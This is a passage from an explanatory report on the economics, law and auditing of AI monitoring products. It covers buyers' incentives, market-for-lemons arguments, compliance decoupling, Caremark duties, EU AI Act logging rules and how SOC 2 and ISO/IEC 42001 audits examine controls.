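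Different people took part in the survey and the simulation, so the gap doesn't show that any particular person was overconfident. The score of 22 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the decisions were or what a strong team would have scored. Elsewhere, the report attributes the same 22 percent to a separate technical exercise, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

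A better study would ask the people responsible for an AI system to predict how many of 20 harmless test events their monitoring would catch, then plant the events and count how many it caught. A team that predicted 18 would have good reason for its confidence if it caught 17, but not if it caught 4, even if its dashboard had shown no problems.

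## Why companies buy monitoring products

A company could compare monitoring products before buying one by planting events and counting how many each product catches. But several people have to agree to the purchase, and most of them are rewarded for something other than a high catch rate.

### What each person gains from the purchase

Suppose the company whose agents update supplier records also sells accounting software. A large customer sends it a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and one question asks whether the company logs and monitors its AI systems. The customer's staff need a complete file on each vendor, partly to show their own auditors, and a "yes" completes it. *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Ruth, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that obtained a certificate for handling payment cards although it held no card numbers. Several customers had wanted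 the certificate because it made their own audits easier.

The questionnaire goes to the chief information security officer (CISO). Ruth and colleagues interviewed 16 current and former CISOs in the United States, who counted helping to close deals as part of their success. One said, "My job isn’t to make us the most secure". They did worry about disasters, and 14 named interrupted operations among their top risks. But they had no good measure of what a security control was worth to the business, so some justified budget requests by citing a compliance requirement, because "you can’t question it". A CISO can make a similar argument by citing a customer's demand.

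Engineering managers earn credit for releasing products on time, and adding a gateway takes them little work. Wang (2026) writes in *AI Governance and Audit for Enterprise LLMs*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that applications can use the gateway with almost no change to their code. Narrowing an agent's permissions takes more work, because engineers have to find out what each agent needs and may break tasks that run well today.

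The legal department wants records it can show a regulator if asked. Procurement staff look at prices and contract terms, which are easy to compare across products, unlike catch rates. A vendor quoted in Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) complained that procurement teams make effectiveness one of their lowest priorities.

The board approves the cybersecurity budget. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) reports interviews from 2021 with 18 executives, directors, CISOs and consultants at large British companies. Most said that the budget is the only cybersecurity decision boards make, and some said that directors avoid technical questions for fear of embarrassment. One director, who said boards were "like dashboards", wanted a chart showing which lines had fallen out of compliance and what it would cost to bring them back. *Inexpert Supervision*,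 a field study of boards, found that some directors without expertise relied on the CISO, whom they were supposed to oversee, to teach them how to oversee cybersecurity.

These groups are small, and the researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts, so the interviews are more useful for understanding the incentives than for estimating how common each one is. Still, everyone involved could do their job well without finding out how many wrong account numbers the product would catch.

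### Two projects that cost $200,000

Suppose a company expects AI errors and misuse to cost it $1 million a year, and it has $200,000 a year to spend. It can buy a dashboard, which would cut these losses by 5 percent and let it answer "yes" on customers' questionnaires, or it can narrow its agents' permissions, which would cut the losses by 40 percent but would not help with the questionnaires. The contracts that depend on the questionnaires would bring in $2 million of profit a year. Answering "yes" raises the chance of winning them from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth $600,000 a year in expected profit.

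| | Dashboard | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected profit from contracts | $600,000 | $0 |
| Cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net benefit | $450,000 | $200,000 |

As a safety measure alone, the dashboard would lose the company $150,000 a year. With the contracts included, it is worth $250,000 more than narrower permissions, and it would remain the better choice as long as the contracts added more than $350,000. A company that can afford only one project can therefore rationally buy the dashboard while knowing it does little for safety.

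The mistake begins when the company records the dashboard as its main reduction in AI risk. Expected losses are still $950,000, but suppose the company's risk register, its list of risks and the measures against them, lists monitoring as cutting losses by 80 percent, to $200,000. The next year the company has money for another project, and an engineer proposes narrowing the agents' permissions, which would cost $200,000 and cut losses by 40 percent. Based on the register, this would save only $80,000, so the board turns it down. It would actually have saved $380,000, so the wrong entry costs the company $180,000 a year.

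The sales benefit is also easier to see than the other one, because a salesperson can name the customers and the value of their contracts. The 5 and 40 percent are estimates, and a real company may have no good way to make them.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. An owner learns from driving a car whether it is a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer can't tell.

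Suppose a good monitoring product is worth $200,000 to a buyer and costs its vendor $150,000 to supply, while a poor one is worth $60,000 and costs $40,000. If half of the products are good but buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $130,000. Vendors of good products can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market or lower their quality. Buyers come to expect poor products and pay at most $60,000. They can then no longer buy a good product, even though they would have paid more than it cost to supply.

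Hidden quality doesn't always have this effect. If 80 percent of the products had been good, buyers would have paid up to $172,000 and the good vendors could have stayed. Akerlof also expected guarantees, brand names and certificates to develop to reassure buyers.

Debate Security argues that cybersecurity is a market for lemons. A vendor that invests in a more effective product spends more and reaches the market later, but customers can't tell that the product is better. A customer that insists on proof also pays more and waits longer than its competitors. Its report cites figures showing that six large cybersecurity companies spent 41 percent of their revenue on sales and marketing, compared with 17 percent at Microsoft. Buyers' inability to judge quality could explain the difference, but so could a crowded, fast-growing market.

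### Grigg's market for silver bullets

Akerlof's model assumes that the seller knows what works. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that in security the seller doesn't know either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but can't easily find out whether it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it would show only what that burglar could do, and the next one may look for a gap that the first missed. The company that made the alarm has the same problem. Ian Grigg, who works on financial cryptography, sorts markets by who has the information:

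| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons, such as used cars |
| **Seller doesn't know** | "Limes", such as insurance, where customers know their own risks best | Silver bullets, such as security |

A silver bullet is a product that people present as effective without any rational way to support the claim. Buyers still have to choose, and Grigg thinks they choose mainly to avoid blame. After a breach, a company loses money directly and may lose more from bad publicity. To show that they are safer, its competitors point to any protection it lacked. Buyers can't tell which product would prevent a breach, but they can easily find out which products everyone else has.

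Suppose an AI gateway costs $200,000 a year and prevents nothing, and a company has a 10 percent chance of a serious AI incident each year. If all its competitors have gateways and it doesn't, an incident would cost it an extra $5 million in lost business. Going without a gateway therefore has an expected cost of $500,000 a year, so the company buys one. If no competitor has a gateway, nobody would blame the company for lacking one, and it has no reason to buy. An industry could settle into either pattern, depending on what the first few companies bought. In Grigg's account, "best practices" are sets of products that became standard in this way, and companies seldom drop such a set even when critics attack it.

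Grigg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. Copying can also spread real knowledge, since the CISOs whom Ruth and colleagues interviewed told peers which defenses had worked and how attackers had got in. Grigg's argument is also much stronger for attacks than for accidents. Accidental errors, such as a wrong digit, don't adapt to a monitor the way attackers do, so a buyer can learn a lot by planting some to test it. Vendors can measure their products too. Anthropic, for example, published the error rates of its classifier for coding agents.

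The remedy depends on which theory is right. If vendors already know how well their products work, customers can demand the figures or a guarantee. If nobody knows, someone has to test the products first. About two-thirds of the people interviewed for Debate Security's report proposed independent assessments, which would help in either case.

### Whether buyers can judge effectiveness

Debate Security's evidence comes from more than 100 interviews between April and September 2020, about half of them with CISOs. Ninety percent of interviewees thought security technology was less effective than it needed to be. None referred to a common definition of effectiveness, and almost all needed a couple of minutes to think about how to answer the question.

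One chief technology officer estimated that 80 percent of organizations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19 percent examine it to some extent, and 1 percent test it fully. Some other interviewees broadly agreed, but the numbers are a guess. More than half of the CISOs said they relied on advice from peers. If the guess is roughly right, most of that advice comes from people who haven't fully tested the product either.

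Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for the author's time. The interviewer also proposed the lemons theory to participants after the open questions, and everyone who saw a problem with effectiveness agreed with it. People often agree with a plausible explanation an interviewer offers, so their agreement is weak support for the theory.

A survey by the Ponemon Institute (2019) reached a similar result with a different method. It found that 53 percent of respondents didn't know how well their security tools were working. Axios' *Users in dark about security products' effectiveness* (2019) reports 577 responses. OODA Loop's *53% of enterprises have no idea if their security tools are working* (2019) adds that 63 percent had seen a tool falsely report that it had stopped an attack. AttackIQ, which took part in the survey, sells software that tests security tools, so it benefits when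 companies doubt the tools they have.

Larry Ponemon, who founded the institute, told Axios that the truth might be "a lot worse", because people tend to overstate their confidence. But a manager who admits to not knowing has a reason to run a test, and is in a better position than one who is wrongly sure.

Companies' ratings of their own controls also seem to have little to do with their losses. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) quotes research that Forrester did for Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every company rated its controls equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Luck and attackers' choices could explain some of that variation, but companies that measured their controls would probably not all have rated them the same.

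There is also some evidence that companies copy one another. *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (Moore, Dynes and Chang, 2015) reports that most firms used to base their security spending mainly on industry best practice, without a detailed understanding of their own risks. By the time of the study, nearly all of the 40 participating firms used a formal framework to set priorities, but ENR reports that they generally paid more attention to process than to outcomes. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026*, a survey of 650 CISOs, 41 percent still said they couldn't connect the return on their spending to reductions in risk.

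This evidence concerns security tools in general, and none of the studies compared buyers' opinions of a product with its measured catch rate. But AI gateways are newer than most security tools, so buyers have had less time to learn which ones work.

### Questionnaires, feature lists and analyst categories

When a customer asks, "Do you monitor your AI systems?", a company can truthfully answer "yes" whether it records 59 percent of its AI sessions or 99 percent, and even if nobody opens the alerts. The question therefore gives companies a reason to buy a monitoring product, but no reason to spend more to make it work.

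Most vendors give the answer the customer wants. In 2020, RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed 154 professionals who manage vendor risk. Of the companies with a vendor-risk program, 84 percent used questionnaires. Eighty-one percent of companies reported that at least three-quarters of their vendors claimed perfect compliance with their security requirements, but only 14 percent were highly confident that vendors met them. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, but the pattern is plausible because a vendor that admits to a weakness may lose the sale. ISACA (2026) writes that companies designed most of these programs to document compliance rather than to prevent breaches.

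Feature lists have a similar effect when a company compares products. If a list includes detection of personal data, every gateway with such a filter gets a check mark, whether the filter catches 50 percent of the data or 95. Debate Security found that vendors put their effort into whatever buyers assess. A vendor that can afford only one improvement will therefore tend to add a missing feature before improving one that already has a check mark.

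Analysts' categories can become another item on the list. Wang's article mentions that TrueFoundry appears in the *Market Guide for AI Gateways* from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. Gartner's market guides describe a type of product and name representative vendors, without ranking them. A listing helps a buyer draw up a shortlist and show a board that the product belongs to a recognized category, but it is not a test result.

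Customers could ask for evidence that monitoring works. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one attendee asked whether commercial tools for monitoring AI were available, and then, "Has anyone assessed them?" Another said that customers have to want monitoring before anyone builds it, since otherwise they have no reason to pay for the extra feature. The same probably applies to evidence. Vendors will supply monitoring if customers ask only whether a company has it, but they have a reason to measure how many planted events it caught last quarter if customers ask for that too.

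### What two gateway vendors promise

Marketing for AI gateways addresses the people who have to approve the purchase. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is an AI Gateway?* labels its examples with job titles. It offers chief information security officers and lawyers proof of compliance for regulators and auditors, chief technology officers a way to trace faults, and chief information officers a way to keep AI spending within budget. It also promises that the gateway will stop unsafe activity "before damage occurs", and describes every AI operation as flowing through the gateway, which is true only of the operations that a company manages to route through it.

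In Wang's story, the compliance team at a fictional company called Northwind asks Mei, a manager, which teams sent customer data to which AI providers in the last quarter, and she can't answer. The company knows of no breach or overspending. The gateway would solve her problem by giving the company an audit trail "we can hand to a regulator". This would be useful and could save weeks of work after a real leak. But Mei's problem is that she can't answer a question, and a product can solve that completely without preventing any harm.

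Both vendors describe features that can prevent harm, such as blocking requests and limiting which tools an agent may use. Neither says how many harmful actions these features catch or how many harmless ones they block. Wang openly states the product's limits, calling a gateway "a control, not a compliance certification." Wang also warns that anyone who markets one as compliance with the EU's AI Act is overstating it, though a buyer who reads only the headings could easily miss the warning.

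### Cost, debugging and minimum standards

Many companies have a good reason to buy a gateway regardless of risk, because it can save them money. Palo Alto Networks describes how a gateway can reuse answers to repeated questions and send simple tasks to cheaper models. If a company spends $2 million a year on AI models and saves 15 percent, a $200,000 gateway leaves it $100,000 ahead. The finance team can check the saving against the model providers' invoices instead of relying on the vendor's word. Engineers can also tell within weeks whether traces help them fix faults faster.

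Some of these features are also controls. In Wang's example, the gateway limits one employee's runaway script to 1,000 requests a day, which prevents a large bill. A company that buys a gateway to control costs is not mistaken if it records the benefit as lower costs. The limit would not prevent a wrong account number, which can occur in a single request.

Standard questionnaires also save a lot of work. Before they existed, a vendor with 200 customers might have had to answer 200 different sets of questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) criticizes the practice but credits the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, introduced in 2005, with streamlining the process and giving the industry a common standard. Even a yes-or-no question can exclude a vendor that keeps no logs, if the vendor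 answers honestly.

Most of the CISOs whom Ruth and colleagues interviewed described compliance as a "floor", and half thought that it made security easier or was closely aligned with it. External requirements can also get a board to fund useful work that it would otherwise refuse. But one CISO in a regulated industry said that senior leaders pay for compliance and contractual promises first, and that a CISO who gets any more money to manage risk is doing well. A company like that would spend the $200,000 on the dashboard but might not restrict the agents' permissions.

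## How legal duties reward having a monitoring system

Lawmakers, judges and prosecutors also give companies reasons to buy monitoring products. They can check whether a company has a monitoring system much more easily than whether the system prevents harm, so a company may earn legal credit for a system that prevents very little.

### Two kinds of decoupling

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organizations adopt departments, procedures and techniques because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work. Adopting them brings legitimacy and money. Using an accepted technique also "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

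However, standard procedures often fit the work badly, and enforcing them strictly would make the work worse. Since managers would lose legitimacy if they dropped the procedures, many organizations keep them on paper while staff work in other ways, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The gap can last for years because managers keep inspections rare or make them ceremonial, and outsiders often prefer not to look closely either. Meyer and Rowan don't consider this fraud, since most people involved act in good faith and assume others do too.

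They offer a theory but don't test it with data. They also expect less decoupling where customers can easily judge the product. An accounts department would soon notice if a monitoring product crashed every day, but it might never notice if the product missed rare errors.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes policy–practice decoupling, in which people don't follow a policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose the company whose agents update supplier records has a policy that an analyst must open every alert within an hour. Leaving alerts unopened would be policy–practice decoupling. It would be means–ends decoupling if analysts opened every alert on time but no alert rule covered wrong account numbers.

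An auditor can find the unopened alerts by comparing time stamps with the policy, but the missing alert rule is harder to find because every record shows staff doing what they should. Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential of the two. They say it makes organizations more complex, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their main goals. A company that responded to every AI incident by adding another dashboard would fit this description.

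### Why strict rules can make results worse

Means–ends decoupling is most common in fields where outsiders struggle to see what organizations do, what causes the results, and what the results are. Wijen (2014) calls these fields opaque in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*. His main example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for responsibly caught fish. Some studies have found that these standards help, while others have found little or no effect, or even a negative one.

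To stop companies from adopting a standard in name only, its designers write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". But the causes of harm are complex and differ from place to place, so uniform rules often fit badly, and they leave people little freedom to adapt. Wijen concludes that measures against policy–practice decoupling (adopting rules without following them) can worsen means–ends decoupling (following rules without achieving their purpose).

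The same conflict can arise in AI monitoring. Suppose a company's AI systems run 100,000 sessions a year. Of these, 10,000 change supplier records, and 0.5 percent of those changes leave a wrong account number. A rule requires staff to review 1,000 sessions chosen at random. About 100 of them will be supplier changes, so the reviewers will find one wrong number every two years on average. If staff could choose the sessions, they could review 1,000 supplier changes and find about five wrong numbers a year. But they could also review 1,000 spelling corrections, and a regulator who saw only the number of completed reviews couldn't tell the difference.

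Wijen's argument is conceptual, and he thinks better design can reduce the conflict, for example by getting companies to adopt a standard's goals as their own. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) examines how some companies keep their practices tied to the intended goals. AI monitoring is also less opaque for some harms than for others. For example, a clerk can phone suppliers to count wrong account numbers.

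Compliance theater is visibly following rules in a way that does little for their purpose. It can come from either kind of decoupling, so even a company that follows every rule can practice it. Compliance theater only has to satisfy a regulator, a court or a customer, so it may leave everyone at the company as worried as before, unlike security theater, which makes people feel safer.

### How judges came to accept companies' own policies

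Lauren Edelman, a professor of law and sociology at Berkeley, developed a theory of how the law can come to reward such conformity. Her theory concerns American employment discrimination laws, which say little about what an employer must do to comply. Employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, managers and lawyers began to think of them as compliance, and judges eventually did too. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help determine what the law means.

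Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to study which side won. Trained law students coded how each judge treated 45 types of policy or procedure. They recorded "deference" when a judge treated a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. They did not record deference if the judge examined the structure even minimally. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The effect was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees.

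Some courts deferred to employers' procedures despite evidence that the procedures were flawed. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court counted a dismissed employee's failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the company's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The judge acknowledged this defect but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

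Other judges looked more closely, as in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), where the company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that the promotion would not have broken it.

The statistics don't prove that deference caused employers to win, because a judge who has already decided for the employer on other grounds may mention its policy as extra support. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the court, the year and many characteristics of the employee, but they had no direct measure of how strong the employee's evidence was. The opinions predate AI monitoring, but they show how judges can come to trust a company's own structures, and a judge who doesn't understand an AI gateway might be tempted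 to trust it in the same way.

Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that some internal structures work, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of this research, that they are only symbols. Agreements with goals and timetables for which the employer was accountable increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programs did little. It is therefore better for judges to ask what a structure has achieved than to give no credit for any structure, which would leave employers with less reason to build good ones.

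### Krawiec's "cosmetic compliance"

In many fields, American courts and regulators reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of such a program, and that courts struggle to judge whether it works, particularly after something has gone wrong.

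This can weaken deterrence. Suppose an illegal practice earns a company $1.5 million and carries a 20 percent chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $2 million, so the practice doesn't pay. Now suppose the company spends $100,000 on a program that changes nobody's behavior but persuades a court to halve the penalty. The expected penalty falls to $1 million, and the practice is worth $400,000:

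$1.5 million − (0.20 × $5 million) − $0.1 million = $0.4 million

Honest companies also pay for monitoring systems. Like the security buyers in Grigg's account, they have to match their competitors to avoid blame, which in this case would come from a court after an employee breaks a rule.

Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programs worked. More than 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code. But when a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, they overwhelmingly said the code had not changed their behavior. Only three large studies had tested the kinds of program recommended by the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges use to set penalties for convicted companies. None found that the programs deterred violations. In one, companies with more of the recommended structures had more willful and repeated violations of workplace safety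 law.

That last result could mean that some companies use compliance programs as cover, as the researchers suspected. But companies may also adopt programs because they have already been in trouble, so the violations may have led to the programs. These are only three studies, all more than 20 years old, and they concern codes, training and reporting procedures. An AI gateway can block a request, which an ethics code can't, even if a court would struggle to judge how often the gateway blocks the right ones.

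Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law and may use their programs to do so, but objects to giving large legal rewards for programs without good evidence that they work.

### The Caremark duty

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal duty to oversee their companies. It is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after its employees allegedly made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them.

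Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors did a poor job.

In *Stone*, AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court found its directors not liable because the bank's reporting system was reasonable, even though it had failed. The decision protects directors from having to pay for every employee's mistake, and few people would want the job without that protection. But when directors win a Caremark case, it doesn't show that the company's monitoring worked.

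The duty does have some force. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company pointed to its safety manuals, government inspections and outside audits. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no process for hearing about food safety regularly. A company could make the same mistake even if its engineers had an excellent AI dashboard, if nobody told the board about serious incidents.

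A quarterly report based on the dashboard would probably help directors show that they had a reporting system, whether or not it covered the right harms. Better monitoring could increase their legal risk, because a report showing many wrong account numbers would be evidence that they knew about the problem. Directors who acted on the report would have a strong defense, though. Those who avoided asking for information might be accused of making no effort.

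### What American prosecutors ask

Federal prosecutors use a more demanding test when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells them to ask whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They consider how the program performed at the time of the offense and whether the company has improved it since.

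To judge whether a compliance program works in practice, prosecutors look at how the company tests it, investigates misconduct and corrects the causes. The September 2024 version added questions about AI, including whether the company monitors and tests its AI to see if it works as intended, and how quickly it can detect and correct decisions that conflict with the company's values. A log could help answer these questions, but a company that had never checked an AI decision would have little evidence that its AI works as intended.

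These questions closely match the auditors' distinction between design and operating effectiveness. They don't remove Krawiec's difficulty, since prosecutors still have to judge a program after it has failed at least once. The department reasonably accepts that one offense doesn't prove a program was ineffective, since even a program that prevents 95 percent of offenses will miss some. Prosecutors therefore need other evidence, much of which comes from the company. They also ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, so a company whose agent accidentally sends a payment to the wrong account would probably never hear from them.

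### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives more detail about what people must do with monitoring data. Its logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A system that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but an agent that updates supplier records probably would not.

In July 2026 the EU gave companies more time to prepare by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to National Law Review, the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now August 2, 2028.

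The table applies the four main duties to an employer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Vendor | Build the system so that it can log relevant events automatically throughout its life |
| 14, human oversight | Vendor | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it |
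| 26, use | Employer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitor the system, act on risks and keep the logs |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Vendor | Collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still complies with the Act |

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", but it doesn't itself require anyone to read the logs. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and support the monitoring that Articles 26 and 72 require.

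The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's unfinished guide to the Act, lists all four as minimum requirements without saying that they apply only to these systems. A company relying on such a list might spend money on entries the law doesn't require and neglect events that matter more for its own system.

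Suppose the logs show that the ranking system has begun to place applicants over 50 near the bottom. An employer that stored the logs for six months, the general minimum under Article 26, but never examined them would have met its duty to keep records but not its duty to monitor. An employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must promptly inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system. Article 72 requires the vendor to look for the same problem across its customers. The compliance guide *Record keeping* quotes the Act's definition of this work, which is to "collect and review experience gained from the use" of the vendor's systems.

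On paper, the Act covers most of the steps between recording an event and preventing a harm, but how well it works will depend on enforcement. An inspector can quickly confirm that six months of logs exist, but needs much longer to find out whether an overseer is competent or has the authority to stop the system. Words such as "competence" and "support" also leave employers room to decide what compliance looks like, and the process Edelman described began with the same kind of leeway. Ben Green's objection that people often can't do the oversight a policy assigns to them also applies here. Article 14 partly answers it by requiring systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, if regulators demand evidence that the design achieves this.

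Ordinary logs may not contain such evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a ranking without showing whether she had opened any of the applications. Recording which applications she opened would help an investigator, but it would mean closer surveillance of employees, and it could become another formality if recruiters learned to open applications without reading them.

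### A startup installs Langfuse

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) is a rare field study of how such a duty reaches the people who build the software. It followed a startup that makes AI tools for training and guiding industrial workers and had about ten people in development and related roles. None of the startup's products was high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer.

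Jarvers drew 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight of the company's staff, seven of them engineers or developers, attended a workshop to decide how to meet them. The workshop lasted 90 minutes, the most the company's leaders would pay for. Participants completed surveys before and after, and an outside researcher helped run the session and took notes. The study then tracked three of the resulting projects for eight weeks.

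One project was to install Langfuse, an open-source observability tool that records a model's inputs, outputs, response times, token use and cost. It would help the company meet Article 12, and the engineers already wanted it for finding faults. Two developers set it up on the company's own cloud systems. They hit a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a longer delay could have made the company miss a customer's delivery deadline. They finished in time, after about 32 person-hours.

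Langfuse was soon running in the company's live product as well as in development and testing. Engineers had previously relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," one engineer said. The tool that brought this benefit also served a legal purpose. The law may have had little influence, since the engineers had already planned to install Langfuse, but the workshop gave them another reason to do it.

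Langfuse still recorded only which customer organization had used the AI, not which person. Recording the person would have meant changing how the software handles logins and logs, and it might have conflicted with privacy. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare this gap with the rule in Article 12 that logs must identify the people who verified a result. That rule covers only remote biometric identification, so the startup's training tools would probably not have to meet it even if they became high-risk for another reason. The gap still matters in practice because the company can't use these logs to tell whether the person responsible for checking an output did so.

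The study also doesn't report how often engineers examined the logs when no customer had complained, or whether errors became less common. The evidence of benefit comes mostly from the one engineer's account. As described, the tool mainly helps the company correct faults that customers have already noticed. The plan for the following year included using the monitoring data in the company's risk identification work, which could help it find faults earlier.

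Making that connection may be harder than the installation was. Workshop participants rated logging as valuable but placed formal risk management in the "Money Pit", the corner of their chart for work with low impact and high effort. They thought it served auditors more than themselves. Developers felt similarly about technical documentation. The governance officer and three developers spent about eight hours drawing software diagrams for the documentation, and the developers judged the benefits beyond compliance "negligible". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously when they can see how it helps users or themselves, and may treat other requirements as a formality.

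The evidence comes from one small company that had volunteered for the work, and participants may have answered politely because the person studying them was also a colleague. Some became more positive about governance, and one wrote that they now saw it "less like a necessary evil". But after the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources.

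## What audits and certificates test

A customer or director who can't inspect a company's AI monitoring may ask for an independent auditor's opinion of it. This is often a SOC 2 report, which covers a service provider's controls, or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how an organization manages AI. The company that wants either document chooses and pays the auditor and largely decides what the auditor will examine.

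| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Design of controls | Design and operation of controls | System for managing AI |
| Time covered | One date | A period, usually 3 to 12 months | Three years, with yearly checks |
| Main evidence | Documents and interviews | The same, plus samples of records from the period | Documents, interviews and samples of records |
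| Result | Opinion that the design is suitable | Opinion that the controls also worked | Certificate that the system meets the standard |

### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for System and Organization Controls 2 (SOC 2) reports. Licensed independent accountants use these criteria to assess controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to include any of the other four.

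Suppose the company whose agents update supplier records also sells the agent to users of its accounting software, and those customers want a SOC 2 report. The company first decides which products and categories the report will cover. Processing integrity is the category that most directly covers whether the agent enters the right account number. If the company leaves it out, the auditor can give a favorable opinion without checking any account numbers.

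Next, the company describes the system and its controls, and states in writing that the controls are suitable. One control might require an analyst to review every alert from the AI gateway within a working day. The company doesn't need a control for every example in the AICPA's guidance. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criteria in substance.

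For a Type I report, the auditor reads the alert policy, interviews the analyst and judges whether the control would work if people followed it. For a Type II report, the auditor also asks for a list of the period's alerts, picks a sample and looks for evidence that someone reviewed each sampled alert on time. For a control that staff perform many times a day, auditors commonly sample about 25 cases.

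The auditor then writes an opinion. An unqualified opinion means the description is fair and the controls were suitable in all important respects and, in a Type II report, that the controls also operated effectively. The auditor can instead qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. A Type II report also lists each test and its result, so a reader can learn that the analyst reviewed 2 of the 25 alerts late even if the opinion is favorable. Customers who check only that a report exists miss this information.

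The SOC 2 criteria may soon address AI more directly. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until January 15, 2027, and KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI.

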